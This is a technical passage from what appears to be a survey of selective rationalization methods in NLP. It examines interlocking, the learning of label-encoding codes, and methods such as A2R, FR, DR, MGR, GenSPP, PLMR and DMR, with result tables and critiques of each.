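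The selector computes one set of attention weights, which has two uses:

- The attention-based predictor encodes the full text and weights the resulting vectors by α.
- The rationale-based predictor receives only a hard selection, such as the sentence with the largest weight.

Both predictors learn to predict the label, and an extra term penalizes disagreement between them. With L_a and L_r for the losses of the attention-based and rationale-based predictors, the objectives are

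selector and attention-based predictor: minimize L_a + λ L_JS,

rationale-based predictor: minimize L_r + λ L_JS.

L_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predicted distributions, which is the mean of their KL divergences from their average. If one predictor gives the positive label a 90% probability and the other gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.06. It is zero when the distributions are identical and can't exceed 0.69.

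The selector receives gradients only through the attention-based predictor, from that predictor's prediction loss and its side of the disagreement term. A rationale-based predictor trained only on the wrong sentence therefore can't directly penalize the selector for moving its weight to a better one. Yu and colleagues also chose this design because gradients through attention are much more stable than the policy gradients that hard selection requires.

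The disagreement term discourages the selector from putting attention weight on uninformative words. The attention-based predictor encodes the text with a recurrent network before applying the weights, so the vector for one word can contain information from the words around it. Without the term, the selector could put its weight almost anywhere and the prediction might still be good. A predictor that receives only the hard selection would then often give a different prediction, which the term penalizes.

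But the term can also hinder the selector. If the rationale-based predictor is stuck on the first sentence, one way to make the two predictors agree is to put the attention there too. A larger λ therefore moves the selector's loss back toward the concave one. Yu and colleagues set λ to 1 and found that A2R works reasonably well for values from about 0.1 to 2. They also tried raising λ from 0 to 1 over ten epochs (passes through the training data), which should let the selector find a good position first, but the results were slightly worse in almost every setting.

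Neither theorem covers the combined loss. A curve between a convex and a concave one can still have a bad local minimum, so the evidence for A2R is experimental. After training, users discard the attention-based predictor, and the model predicts from the selected words alone.

### Pushing both models toward the first sentence

Yu and colleagues tested RNP and A2R in two situations designed to cause interlocking. Both models chose one sentence from each beer review to explain its aroma or palate rating. The first sentence of a review usually describes the beer's appearance. It overlaps with the human-marked rationale in only 0.5% of the test reviews for aroma and 0.2% for palate, so a model that selects it is almost always wrong.

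The first test trains the rationale-based predictor on only the first sentence of each review for 10, 15 or 20 epochs, then adds an untrained selector and trains the whole model as usual. In *FR*, Liu and colleagues later devised the reverse test, which starts from a badly trained selector. The table shows percentages, and "first" is the share of reviews from which the model selected the first sentence.

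| Aspect, epochs on first sentences | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP first | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 | A2R first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 10 | 82.6 | 61.5 | 14.5 | 84.5 | 69.2 | 10.4 |
| Aroma, 15 | 80.4 | 49.3 | 31.2 | 81.8 | 51.7 | 35.7 |
| Aroma, 20 | 76.8 | 11.0 | 80.5 | 80.0 | 46.3 | 41.5 |
| Palate, 10 | 77.3 | 5.5 | 63.9 | 82.8 | 45.5 | 27.5 |
| Palate, 15 | 77.1 | 1.3 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 27.7 | 58.0 |
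| Palate, 20 | 75.6 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 76.7 | 0.6 | 97.0 |

More training on first sentences made both models worse. RNP failed on palate after only 10 epochs, choosing the first sentence in 64% of reviews. Its F1 of 5.5 means that its other choices were mostly wrong too. A2R did much better in most settings, but after 15 epochs on aroma, it chose the first sentence slightly more often than RNP did.

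The second test gives the models an easy clue instead of a bad start. Yu and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the beginning of every review. With a bias of 0.8, 80% of positive reviews got a comma and 20% a full stop, and negative reviews got the reverse. The punctuation alone then predicts 80% of the labels. A model can predict more of them from the right sentence, so selecting the punctuation is still the worse solution.

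| Aspect, bias | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | RNP first | A2R accuracy | A2R F1 | A2R first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aroma, 0.7 | 84.7 | 63.4 | 12.6 | 85.5 | 69.0 | 12.2 |
| Aroma, 0.75 | 84.4 | 52.3 | 25.3 | 85.3 | 60.5 | 20.9 |
| Aroma, 0.8 | 83.3 | 3.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 | 53.2 | 29.8 |
| Palate, 0.7 | 83.9 | 47.3 | 24.3 | 83.5 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| Palate, 0.75 | 80.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 82.8 | 47.9 | 22.0 |
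| Palate, 0.8 | 82.0 | 0.6 | 100.0 | 83.6 | 43.5 | 29.6 |

RNP's F1 on aroma dropped abruptly from 52.3 to 3.4 when the bias rose from 0.75 to 0.8, while A2R's fell only from 60.5 to 53.2. We would expect such a sudden drop if the loss has two separate minima, because a small change in bias could then decide which one training reaches. But Yu and colleagues don't report how much these results varied between runs, so the exact point of collapse may be partly due to chance.

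RNP's poor selections were hard to detect from its accuracy. In the four settings where it chose the first sentence at least 99.9% of the time, its accuracy was still about 76% to 83%. RNP's F1 fell from 51.0 on the ordinary palate task to 0.6 with a bias of 0.8, while its accuracy fell only 1.8 points from 83.8%. Yu and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing which version of each model to report by its accuracy on development data, which can easily miss this failure.

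The wrong sentence works so well for two reasons. Beers that look good also tend to get high ratings for aroma and palate, so RNP reached 75.6% accuracy on palate from first sentences even without added punctuation. The punctuation probably accounts for the rest. RNP chose the first sentence of every review at bias levels of both 0.75 and 0.8, but its accuracy on palate was 2 points higher at the stronger bias. This suggests that the accuracy figures come from reviews with the punctuation, although the F1 scores in the table come from reviews without it.

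When Yu and colleagues added the same punctuation to the annotated test reviews, RNP was more easily distracted than A2R. On palate with a bias of 0.7, the share of first sentences rose from 24.3% to 36.8% for RNP and from 18.8% to 23.6% for A2R. At 0.8, RNP's F1 was already too low to fall further, but A2R's fell from 43.5 to 38.6. The clue therefore affected A2R's selector too. The attention-based predictor can also learn from the punctuation, and A2R's loss does not distinguish a clue that happens to predict the label from real evidence.

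### When the soft model fails as well

A2R failed completely in one setting, the palate reviews after 20 epochs of training on first sentences. It selected the first sentence in 97% of the reviews, and its F1 was 0.6, the same as RNP's.

To test whether interlocking was the cause, Yu and colleagues set λ to zero. The selector and the attention-based predictor then train as an ordinary attention model, which their theory says should not interlock. The hard selections were almost as bad, with the selector choosing the first sentence 97.3% of the time and an F1 of 2.2. They concluded that interlocking may not be the cause and suggested gradient saturation in the predictor instead.

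In rough terms, saturation would weaken the selector's training signal as the predictor becomes more certain. With cross-entropy, the error signal at the predictor's output is the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. A predictor that gives the right label a probability of 0.7 produces a signal of 0.3, but at 0.99 the signal is 0.01. After 20 epochs on the same sentences, the predictor may be nearly certain about most of its training reviews, which would leave the selector with very little to learn from. The two predictors in A2R share a recurrent network, so training one on first sentences also affects the other.

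Yu and colleagues didn't measure the gradients, and memorization would explain the result equally well. If the predictor had memorized the label that goes with each review's first sentence, the training loss would already be close to zero, and a better sentence could barely lower it. The first sentence would then be a poor choice only for new reviews. In either case, the convexity theorem doesn't rule out locking in a poor selection, because it describes the loss once the predictor has fully adapted to each set of weights, not how long a badly trained predictor takes to adapt.

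Later work showed that a model can recover from this start. *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) repeated the test with the same batch size and learning rate for the first-sentence training. Its method, which aligns the rationale with the full text, did better than RNP and A2R in every setting, though the comparison isn't exact because the scores for those two come from the original paper. The method was only slightly affected on palate. If saturation was the problem, it wasn't severe enough to stop every method.

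### Results without an induced trap

The next table compares rationale F1 in ordinary training. On beer reviews, RNP and A2R select one sentence. On film reviews, they select individual words, with a strong penalty for keeping more than 20% of the text or more than ten separate phrases.

| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 72.8 | 65.9 | 51.0 | 24.1 |
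| RNP with adversary | 68.2 | 66.7 | 50.3 | 28.0 |
| Bastings and colleagues | 71.5 | 68.1 | 46.7 | 27.0 |
| A2R | 72.9 | 70.0 | 58.0 | 34.9 |

A2R's F1 on palate is 7 points higher than RNP's, but its accuracy is only 0.2 points higher (84.0% against 83.8%). On film reviews, A2R also beat a published BERT-based version of RNP, which scored 32.2.

Yu and colleagues attribute the gains to less interlocking, and as evidence they examined what RNP selected during training. On aroma and palate, RNP chose comments about the beer overall in more than 20% of reviews throughout the first seven epochs. On palate, it also chose comments about aroma in more than 20% of reviews during the first six. They saw no severe problem of this kind on appearance, where A2R has almost no advantage.

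This pattern fits their account but doesn't prove it. An early preference for overall comments shows that RNP started with a poor selection, but interlocking also requires that it stayed there. Because the ratings are correlated, a selector could also choose these comments because they predict the label well. A2R's selector also differs from RNP's in that it doesn't learn from noisy policy gradients. That alone could improve its selections, particularly on film reviews, where the training set has only 1,600 texts and Yu and colleagues present no evidence about interlocking. Testing an A2R-style model with the same gradients but a concave loss would help separate the effect of interlocking from that of noisy gradients.

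Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) object to the beer data more broadly in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*. They decided not to use the dataset after finding overlap between its training, development and test sets. They also criticize its small annotated test sets, in which each text was annotated by only one person. The overlap would mostly inflate accuracy, which is one more reason not to rely on accuracy.

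### Removing the dependence

For a fixed predictor, the loss is linear in the selector's policy, so it has no bad local minima. A predictor that doesn't learn from the selector's choices therefore can't cause interlocking. REAL-X has this property, and so does the single-network method in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, which lists interlocking among the common problems it avoids. However, such a predictor gets little or no training on short rationales.

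Ruggeri and Signorelli argue that A2R and similar methods only reduce interlocking. FRESH avoids interlocking, but its selector can't learn from the predictor's errors. Ruggeri and Signorelli's method, GenSPP, still has a predictor that specializes in the selections, but the predictor doesn't carry over what it learned from earlier ones.

1. Create a population of selectors with random weights.
2. For each selector, train a new predictor from scratch while the selector stays fixed.
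3. Score each selector by how well its predictor does and how short and continuous its rationales are.
4. Combine the weights of high-scoring selectors, add random noise, and repeat from step 2 with the new population.

Step 2 directly estimates L*, the loss of each selector with its best predictor. This makes the comparison between selections fair, but L* still has a minimum at each end of the two-sentence example. GenSPP deals with this by comparing selectors that may be far apart instead of moving in small steps. For example, it could compare a selector that always keeps sentence 2, with a loss of 2, to one that always keeps sentence 1, with a loss of 1, without crossing the peak between them.

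Ruggeri and Signorelli compared GenSPP with four methods trained by gradient descent, including *FR* but not RNP or A2R. On artificial strings of 20 characters, where a three-character pattern determines the class, GenSPP's rationale F1 was 76.0 and the best of the other methods scored 65.7. On social media posts labeled for hate speech, the scores were 42.6 and 36.2. GenSPP was worse at classifying those posts. Its classification F1 was 69.7, compared with 73.9 for the best alternative.

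On the hate speech data, GenSPP learned to select nothing from harmless posts. Ruggeri and Signorelli present this as an advantage over methods that must keep a fixed share of every text, and an empty rationale is a reasonable explanation for a post with no offensive words. But an empty rationale also encodes the harmless label, and a predictor trained from scratch on the selections can learn that code as easily as one trained jointly. They didn't test the selections with an independent evaluator, so it is unclear how much the predictor relies on the selected words.

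GenSPP is also slow. One run on the hate speech data took about 78 minutes, compared with about 4 minutes for the other methods, even though the posts had at most 30 tokens and the networks were small. Ruggeri and Signorelli expect that evaluating the selectors in parallel would shorten this considerably. However, they haven't tried GenSPP on texts as long as beer reviews, which average about 127 words, or film reviews, which average about 775.

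## Shared encoders, learning rates and other changes to training

Training a new predictor for every selector, as GenSPP does, takes a lot of computation. Methods that need less keep ordinary gradient training but change what the selector and predictor share, how fast each learns, or how many selectors supply the predictor with examples.

One reason to change the training is that the predictor tends to learn faster than the selector. A text of l tokens has 2^l possible masks, so an untrained selector is unlikely to find good words quickly, and meanwhile the predictor can learn to rely on whatever the selector happens to keep. In *FR*, Liu and colleagues gave RNP's two networks different learning rates, which set the size of each training step. Rationales were best when the predictor's rate was about a fifth of the selector's.

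### One encoder for both networks

Most of a selector or predictor consists of an encoder, which turns each token into a vector that reflects its context. RNP has two encoders. FR has one, which does both jobs:

1. The encoder processes the full text, and a linear layer turns each token's vector into a probability of keeping that token.
2. A random draw from these probabilities gives the mask.
3. The same encoder processes the masked text, and a second linear layer predicts the label.

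The selector and predictor share an encoder, and only their linear layers are separate. An encoder that learned only to recognize a dash would be useless for selecting words from a full review, so sharing the encoder limits how far the predictor can specialize.

Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument. They call a token uninformative if adding it to any part of the text leaves the label's probabilities unchanged. Their Theorem 1 states that, at the optimum, FR's predictor gives the same output for any two rationales made entirely of uninformative tokens. For example, if dashes and commas are both uninformative, the model can't use a dash to signal one class and a comma the other.

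According to the proof, adding an uninformative token should not change the prediction, so it should not change which other tokens the selector keeps, or therefore those tokens' vectors. In a recurrent encoder, which processes tokens in order, this means an uninformative token leaves the encoder's internal state unchanged. All uninformative rationales then produce the same state, so the predictor, which uses the same encoder, can't distinguish them.

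Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this theory mainly concerns idealized models that fit the data perfectly. Two steps in the theory are doubtful even for such models. Different masks can lead to the same prediction, so a constant prediction doesn't imply a constant mask. The selector's linear layer also reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to a single probability, so very different vectors can give the same probability. For example, the encoder could distinguish a dash from a comma in a way that this layer ignores.

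Even if the theorem held exactly, the selector could still use one code to pass the label to the predictor. The predictor must treat all uninformative rationales alike, but it can classify them all as negative. The selector could then keep praise from positive reviews and a comma from negative ones, which is Jacovi and Goldberg's default class form.

The experiments support sharing more strongly than the theory does. Liu and colleagues built three-layer encoders and varied the number of shared layers. On hotel cleanliness, rationale F1 was 9.4 with no shared layers, 34.0 with only the last layer shared and 38.3 with all three shared. Accuracy was about 97% in each case.

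### Starting the selector with a code

*FR* also introduced a test of whether a model can abandon a code that its selector has already learned. The procedure for the skewed-selector test is:

1. Train the selector alone to keep the first token of every positive review and drop the first token of every negative one.
2. Stop when its choice matches the label in more than a set percentage of reviews.
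3. Add an untrained predictor and train the whole model as usual.

The predictor can then do fairly well from the start by checking whether the first token is present. The table shows the results on beer palate, in percent.

| Threshold for stopping | RNP accuracy | RNP F1 | FR accuracy | FR F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 87.2 | 43.9 | 84.0 | 59.6 |
| 65 | 83.9 | 42.7 | 81.5 | 63.4 |
| 70 | 84.1 | 10.8 | 88.3 | 58.1 |
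| 75 | 87.6 | 8.8 | 84.8 | 51.0 |

Without the skewed start, RNP's F1 was 65.5 and FR's was 67.0. At the strongest skew, RNP's F1 fell to 8.8. It kept 14.7% of the tokens, and a random selection of that size would score about 13. But RNP was more accurate than FR, so anyone choosing between the two models by accuracy would have picked the one whose rationales were worse than random.

The accuracy figures may be even less informative than they seem, because 785 of the 805 annotated palate reviews are positive. If accuracy was measured on these reviews, as the paper's description suggests, a model that always predicted "positive" would score 97.5%.

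The two models also start from slightly different positions. FR's predictor uses the encoder that the skewed training has already shaped, so only its last layer can start untrained. A code is the obvious explanation for RNP's result, but Liu and colleagues didn't give RNP's selections to an independent evaluator.

FR did much worse when Ruggeri and Signorelli repeated the test on social media posts labeled for hate speech. After they trained the selector on the first-token code for ten epochs, FR's rationale F1 fell from 31.2 to 7.2, while its classification F1 fell only from 72.1 to 71.0. The same training didn't harm FR on their artificial strings. Ten epochs may have produced a stronger code than the 75% threshold did, but the result still shows that a shared encoder doesn't guarantee that a model will recover from such a code.

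### A slower predictor

Instead of sharing an encoder, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Decoupled Rationalization with Asymmetric Learning Rates*, slow the predictor down. Their method, DR, leaves RNP's structure unchanged. They justify it with the predictor's Lipschitz constant, which is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input:

L = max |f(Z₁) − f(Z₂)| / d(Z₁, Z₂),

where f is the predicted probability of a positive label, Z₁ and Z₂ are any two rationales, and d is the distance between them in meaning. A predictor with a large constant can react sharply to a tiny difference, such as a comma in place of a full stop.

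Suppose the predictor gives a rationale from a negative review a probability of 0.1 and one from a positive review a probability of 0.9. The outputs differ by 0.8, so the two rationales must be at least 0.8/L apart. With L = 20, a distance of 0.04 is enough. With L = 2, it must be at least 0.4, so the selector must find words that differ more in meaning.

Liu and colleagues compared text from positive and negative hotel reviews to connect distance with rationale quality. On average, human-marked rationales from the two classes were much farther apart than randomly chosen words. Liu and colleagues then assume that if two rationales from opposite classes are far enough apart, both are probably informative. Their Theorem 1 is that, under this assumption, when a predictor with a small enough constant predicts correctly, the rationales it uses are probably informative.

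The argument depends mostly on this assumption. Words can differ greatly in meaning without being evidence for the label. For example, a selector could keep "glass" for one class and "yesterday" for the other. Praise and complaints about a beer's taste are also far apart in meaning, so a small constant would not stop the selector from using them to predict the smell rating.

Liu and colleagues limited the constant directly by applying spectral normalization, a standard technique that rescales a layer's weights, to the last layer of RNP's predictor. This improved the rationales on all three datasets they tried but made the predictions worse. Instead, they adjusted the learning rate, which avoided the need to choose a fixed limit.

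If e₁ and e₂ are the predictor's errors on the two rationales, then

e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − d(Z₁, Z₂) · L.

Training can allow smaller errors by increasing either factor in the product of d and L. The selector increases d by choosing words that differ more, and the predictor increases L by becoming more sensitive. When the predictor learns slowly, more of the improvement has to come from the selector. In the experiments, the estimated L grew very rapidly when the predictor's learning rate was higher than the selector's and stayed much smaller when it was lower.

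DR sets the predictor's learning rate to the selector's rate multiplied by the share of tokens kept. If the selector keeps 15% of a review, the predictor learns at 15% of the selector's rate. Liu and colleagues reason that a network given only part of the text should learn in smaller steps, but they acknowledge that they have no theory for the best ratio. The exact ratio mattered little as long as it was below 1.

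DR held up better than FR in the skewed-selector test, with an F1 of 59.7 at the strongest skew. It also recovered when the predictor had first been trained for 20 epochs on the first sentences of palate reviews, reaching an F1 of 61.0, compared with 52.9 for FR and 0.6 for both RNP and A2R.

A lower learning rate changes how training proceeds but not the loss function, so any position code that minimizes the loss under joint training still does when the predictor learns slowly. DR makes the predictor less likely to start relying on a code before the selector has found better words. REAL-X goes further, because its predictor never trains on the selector's choices.

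### Several selectors for one predictor

A predictor that learns from several selectors depends less on any one selector's early mistakes. *MGR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) trains three selectors that start from different random weights. Each sends its own rationale to the same predictor, and training lowers the average of the three prediction losses. After training, *MGR* keeps only the first selector, so the finished model works like RNP.

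This could disrupt a code while it is forming. If one selector happens to keep dashes from negative reviews and another keeps them from positive reviews, the predictor can't use a dash to infer the label. But all three selectors are trained to cooperate with the predictor, so they could still converge on a shared code later. In CAR, by contrast, training rewards the opposing selector for breaking any code it can copy.

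The paper's formal argument is that three selectors together produce at least as much variety as one:

H(Z₁, Z₂, Z₃) ≥ H(Z₁).

This is true of any three random variables, and it doesn't imply that the predictor will ignore meaningless words. A second, more informative argument uses a setting like the two-sentence example from the interlocking analysis and assumes that each untrained selector favors the right part of the text with probability p. The predictor then adapts to whichever part the majority favors. With p = 0.6 and a single selector, the predictor adapts to the wrong part 40% of the time. This falls to 35% with three selectors and 27% with nine.

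Adding selectors helps only if p is above 0.5. At p = 0.4, it makes the wrong outcome more likely. Liu and colleagues assume that p is above 0.5 because the real evidence appears with the label more often than misleading text does. But comments on palate make up only about 12% of an annotated review, and an untrained selector may well favor other text.

MGR gives its selectors learning rates of η, 2η and 3η to keep them from behaving alike too soon. Compared with using the same rate for all, this raised F1 from 57.2 to 66.6 on beer palate and by about 2 points on appearance and aroma. The selectors still ended up choosing nearly the same words, since averaging the results of all three improved F1 by at most 0.4 points over keeping only the first.

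MGR's predictor learns at a rate of η/3, a third of the slowest selector's rate. Part of MGR's advantage over RNP may therefore come from slowing the predictor, as DR does. An experiment with three selectors and equal learning rates for every network would help separate this effect from the effect of using multiple selectors.

The table compares rationale F1 for the three methods. The first two rows are separate runs of RNP, one from *FR* and one from the paper on DR.

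| Method | Beer appearance | Beer aroma | Beer palate | Hotel location | Hotel service | Hotel cleanliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP (*FR*) | 72.3 | 58.1 | 65.5 | 47.1 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| RNP (DR paper) | 73.2 | 64.9 | 61.5 | – | – | – |
| FR | 82.8 | 73.4 | 67.0 | 57.1 | 44.8 | 38.7 |
| DR | 84.5 | 77.3 | 67.4 | 57.0 | 47.2 | 41.8 |
| MGR | 83.7 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 56.2 | 45.7 | 40.7 |

All three methods improve on RNP by about 10 points or more on appearance, but by only 1 to 6 points on palate. They differ from one another by less than 4 points, while the two runs of RNP differ by nearly 7 points on aroma, so the ranking of the three methods is unreliable. DR is the simplest to add to an existing model. MGR needs four networks during training. Using five to nine selectors improved its appearance F1 by another 5 or 6 points in a test on reviews with correlated ratings.

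The same research group developed all three methods. Ruggeri and Signorelli independently tested two of them, FR and MGR, but didn't include DR or RNP. FR scored 31.2 on the hate speech posts and MGR scored 29.4. MGR's F1 on the artificial strings was unstable, with a standard deviation of 11 points between runs. When its selector started with the first-token code, MGR's F1 on the posts fell to 14.5.

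### Searching over selectors without gradients

GenSPP's results were much more stable, with a standard deviation of less than 1 point on both datasets. Besides giving each selector a new predictor, it scores the selectors differently. Ordinary training adds the prediction loss to the penalties for long or scattered rationales. A selector with a loss of 0 and a penalty of 1 then gets the same total as one with 0.5 for both. GenSPP's score is instead based on

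√((1 − loss) × (1 − penalty)),

which is 0 for the first selector and 0.5 for the second. The prediction loss also has to stay close to that of a classifier trained on full texts. The search doesn't need gradients, so the score can include such a cutoff. Half of each new population consists of the highest-scoring selectors, and the rest is a random draw that favors high scores.

In the skewed-selector test, GenSPP reached a rationale F1 of 42.8 on the hate speech posts, about the same as without the skew. But Ruggeri and Signorelli put the skewed selector into a population whose other members had random weights, so GenSPP could discard it, while FR and MGR had to unlearn the code. GenSPP's search was slow on the artificial strings, taking about 36 minutes per run compared with 8 for the other methods.

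A method that avoids interlocking can still learn codes. GenSPP searches for the shortest selection that still allows accurate predictions. Jethani and colleagues proved that a code of at most one feature can be optimal for a similar objective, and a wider search may make such a code easier to find. On the hate speech data, GenSPP kept an average of 0.75 tokens per post, compared with about 3.4 for the other methods.

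The artificial strings give more direct evidence of codes. Ruggeri and Signorelli designed them so that a model needs all three characters of a pattern to identify the class, and added fragments of the other classes' patterns as distractions. GenSPP kept only 2.3 characters per string on average, yet its classification F1 was 99.0. FR kept three characters and had a classification F1 of 99.8, but its rationale F1 of 54.1 means that it can have selected the complete pattern in at most about 54% of the strings. If the strings work as designed, both models must have used information from the choice or position of the characters as well as the characters themselves.

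### Why large pretrained encoders gave worse rationales

Most of these experiments use gated recurrent units (GRUs), small recurrent networks trained largely from scratch. A pretrained language model such as BERT usually classifies text better than a GRU but often finds worse rationales. The next table shows F1 on beer appearance, compiled in the paper on DR by Liu and colleagues. It includes the small version of ELECTRA, another pretrained model.

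| Encoder | RNP | FR | DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 72.3 | 82.8 | 84.5 |
| ELECTRA | 13.7 | 14.6 | 87.2 |
| BERT | 14.7 | 29.8 | 85.0 |

Annotators marked about 18% of each review, so a random selection of that size would score about 18. RNP scored below that with both pretrained models. FR wasn't much better with ELECTRA, although in a separate run it classified 86.5% of reviews correctly.

In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues found a milder version of the problem on short reviews of beer aroma. RNP's F1 was 41.8 with a one-layer GRU, 44.9 with a three-layer GRU and 32.0 with BERT. Adding layers improved the GRU's score, so depth alone does not explain BERT's lower one.

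Yuan and colleagues attribute the problem to "homogeneity" among BERT's token vectors. Each layer mixes information from the whole text into every token, so by the last layer the vectors for "caramel" and "the" may be too similar for the selector to easily keep one and drop the other. To measure homogeneity, they summed the variance of each vector dimension across the tokens in a text. The total was much lower in the last layer than in earlier ones for BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, in both base and large versions.

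One weakness of this measure is that the variance also falls if all the vectors get shorter. A bigger problem for the explanation is that DR reached 85.0 with BERT without doing anything to make the token vectors more distinct, so homogeneity can't by itself prevent good selections. Overfitting, where a powerful predictor quickly learns to classify from poor selections, fits DR's success better. Yuan and colleagues also mention overfitting but treat homogeneity as the main cause.

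The failure isn't universal, either. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* tested RNP with a pretrained encoder on film reviews. When RNP kept as many words as the annotators had marked, its F1 was 50.8, compared with 31.2 for random words. A2R scored 48.6, so it gave no advantage here, although it had helped recurrent models on film reviews. The continuity penalty was hard to use with these models because strengthening it soon made them select every word or none.

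### Selecting words in the middle layers

Yuan and colleagues' remedy, PLMR, divides one pretrained model between the two jobs. In the 12-layer version of BERT, it works as follows.

1. The first five layers process the full text.
2. The next two layers each drop some of the tokens, and a dropped token can't return. The tokens that remain form the rationale.
3. The last five layers predict the label.

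The selector therefore works with vectors from the middle of the model, where they are still fairly distinct. Dropping tokens in two stages also limits how much irrelevant words influence the final choice. PLMR adds loss terms that connect its predictions from the rationale to predictions from the full text. The next table shows F1 on short beer reviews, with BERT as the encoder and 10% of the tokens kept.

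| Method | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 25.2 | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| FR | 31.8 | 39.5 | 33.7 |
| PLMR without the full-text terms | 55.0 | 59.5 | 47.1 |
| PLMR | 56.8 | 64.0 | 50.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from the new division of layers and the gradual dropping of tokens. In another comparison, which used reviews of ordinary length and kept about 20% of the tokens, PLMR scored 89.0 on appearance, while FR with a GRU scored 79.6. Larger models no longer caused a collapse, and F1 stayed between 87.5 and 89.3 across six pretrained models. Yuan and colleagues didn't compare PLMR with DR, and they used reviews with correlated ratings, while DR's reviews had uncorrelated ones, so we can't tell from the scores which method is better.

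PLMR may not keep RNP's guarantee that unselected words can't affect the prediction. The paper describes the predictor's input as the masked text, M ⊙ X, but the layers that drop tokens apply the mask to internal vectors, which already contain information from other words. If the last five layers receive those vectors, a word outside the rationale can still influence the predicted label. Comparing rationales with human annotations can't detect this, because it only measures whether the model kept the right words.

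### Learning from a larger model's selections

A newer approach gives the selector examples to imitate. Dai and Goebel (2026), in *Learn from A Rationalist*, describe joint training as a "chicken and egg" problem, since the selector needs a good predictor to guide it and the predictor needs good selections to learn from. They argue that the problem is worse for small networks. Their method, REKD, first trains a larger selector and predictor as a teacher, then trains a smaller student model on

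α · (the student's own loss) + (1 − α) · (its disagreement with the teacher).

The disagreement term compares the two models' predictions and their probabilities of keeping each token. Early in training, a high temperature setting softens these probabilities, so the student learns rough preferences before it has to match definite choices. For IMDB film reviews, the teacher uses the base version of BERT, the students use two smaller versions, and the target is to keep about 10% of the tokens.

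Dai and Goebel report that REKD significantly improves the students' predictions, which was their goal, but better predictions don't show that the rationales are better explanations. If the teacher has learned a code, the student can copy both the selections that carry it and the predictions that decode it. An independent evaluator could test the teacher's selections for such a code before the student learns from them.

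## Matching the rationale to the full text

Another way to guide the selector and predictor is to compare their behavior with that of a classifier trained on full texts. If a rationale contains the important part of a review, a classifier should respond to it much as it does to the whole review.

A criminal case in *Learning from the Best* (Sha, Camburu and Lukasiewicz, 2021) shows why the selector might need such help. The model has to name the crime from a description of someone stealing a phone. Given the right words, the predictor assigns theft a probability of 0.99. If the selector leaves out "he stole a VIVO X9", the probability drops to 0.64. The lower probability indicates that the selector chose poorly, but not which words it missed.

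Output matching compares predicted probabilities, as A2R's disagreement term does. Feature matching compares the vectors a network computes before its final layer. These vectors often have a hundred or more numbers, so they can carry much more detail about what the rationale leaves out.

### Matching both in DMR

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, match outputs and features together. Their method, DMR, first trains a teacher classifier on full texts. It then trains a selector and a predictor with different losses:

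predictor: minimize L_cls + λ₃ L_fm + λ₄ L_om,

selector: minimize L_cls + the penalties for length and continuity.

L_cls is the usual cross-entropy with the true label. The output term, L_om, is the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities for the full text and the predictor's probabilities for the rationale. For the feature term, the predictor processes both the full texts and the rationales in a batch, and the loss compares the two sets of vectors:

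L_fm = ‖E_x − E_z‖ + Σ ‖C_k(x) − C_k(z)‖, summed over k = 2 to 5.

E is the average vector, and C_k is found by raising each feature's deviations from its mean to the power k and then averaging them. This distance is called the central moment discrepancy. Suppose a feature is 0.2 for one full review and 0.8 for another. If it is 0.5 for both rationales, the averages match, but C₂ is 0.09 for the reviews and zero for the rationales. If it is 0.8 for the first review's rationale and 0.2 for the second's, every term matches even though the values are swapped. L_fm compares whole batches, so only the labels and the teacher's outputs link a rationale to its own text.

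Huang and colleagues built DMR on CAR and improved on CAR's F1 for all six beer and hotel aspects. The gain was 14 points on aroma but less than 3 on four of the others. The next table shows F1 on beer reviews when the models kept about 16% of the words.

| Matching losses | Appearance | Aroma | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 36.8 | 42.7 |
| Outputs only | 64.0 | 52.3 | 43.2 |
| Outputs and features | 67.5 | 53.4 | 51.4 |

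Both kinds of matching helped, though the large gain on aroma was unusual. When the rationale contained about 9% or 24% of the words, output matching raised aroma F1 by less than 2 points.

DMR's selector also receives a label. Huang and colleagues used the true label when comparing DMR with CAR and the teacher's predicted label when comparing it with other methods. Because the label helps determine which words the selector chooses, accurate predictions from these rationales are weak evidence that the words are informative.

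### Matching features with an adversary

Sha and colleagues' method, InfoCal, matches features using a discriminator instead. A full-text model is trained alongside the selector and predictor, and the discriminator is trained to classify whether a feature vector came from the full text or the rationale. The selector and predictor are trained to make the two kinds of vector indistinguishable. In DMR, by contrast, the matching losses don't update the selector, which benefits only indirectly through a better predictor.

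On beer reviews with the original numerical ratings, removing the full-text model and discriminator lowered InfoCal's F1 from 84.0 to 79.9 on appearance, from 61.7 to 50.5 on aroma and from 71.7 to 65.2 on palate. Removing instead the term that uses a language model to favor fluent phrases lowered F1 more, to 65.0, 47.1 and 60.4. Much of InfoCal's advantage therefore comes from selecting fluent phrases.

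### Why matching doesn't rule out a code

Suppose a full-text model gives a 100-token review an 87% probability of being positive. The selector processes the same review, so it can learn to compute the same probability. It can then signal any whole percentage from 0 to 100 by which token it keeps, or by keeping none. If the predictor learns to decode the signal, it also outputs 87%. The outputs match even though the kept token means nothing, so output matching can't distinguish this code from a good rationale.

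*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* similarly objects that the two partly separate predictors in DMR and A2R can agree without relying on the same content. The noise experiments by Storek and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for this. Adding noise improved their model's rationales even though the model already included A2R's disagreement term, but the reasons may be unrelated to codes.

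In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan and colleagues use a one-sided kind of matching that has the same weakness. Their loss includes

L_match = λ h(L_rationale − L_full text),

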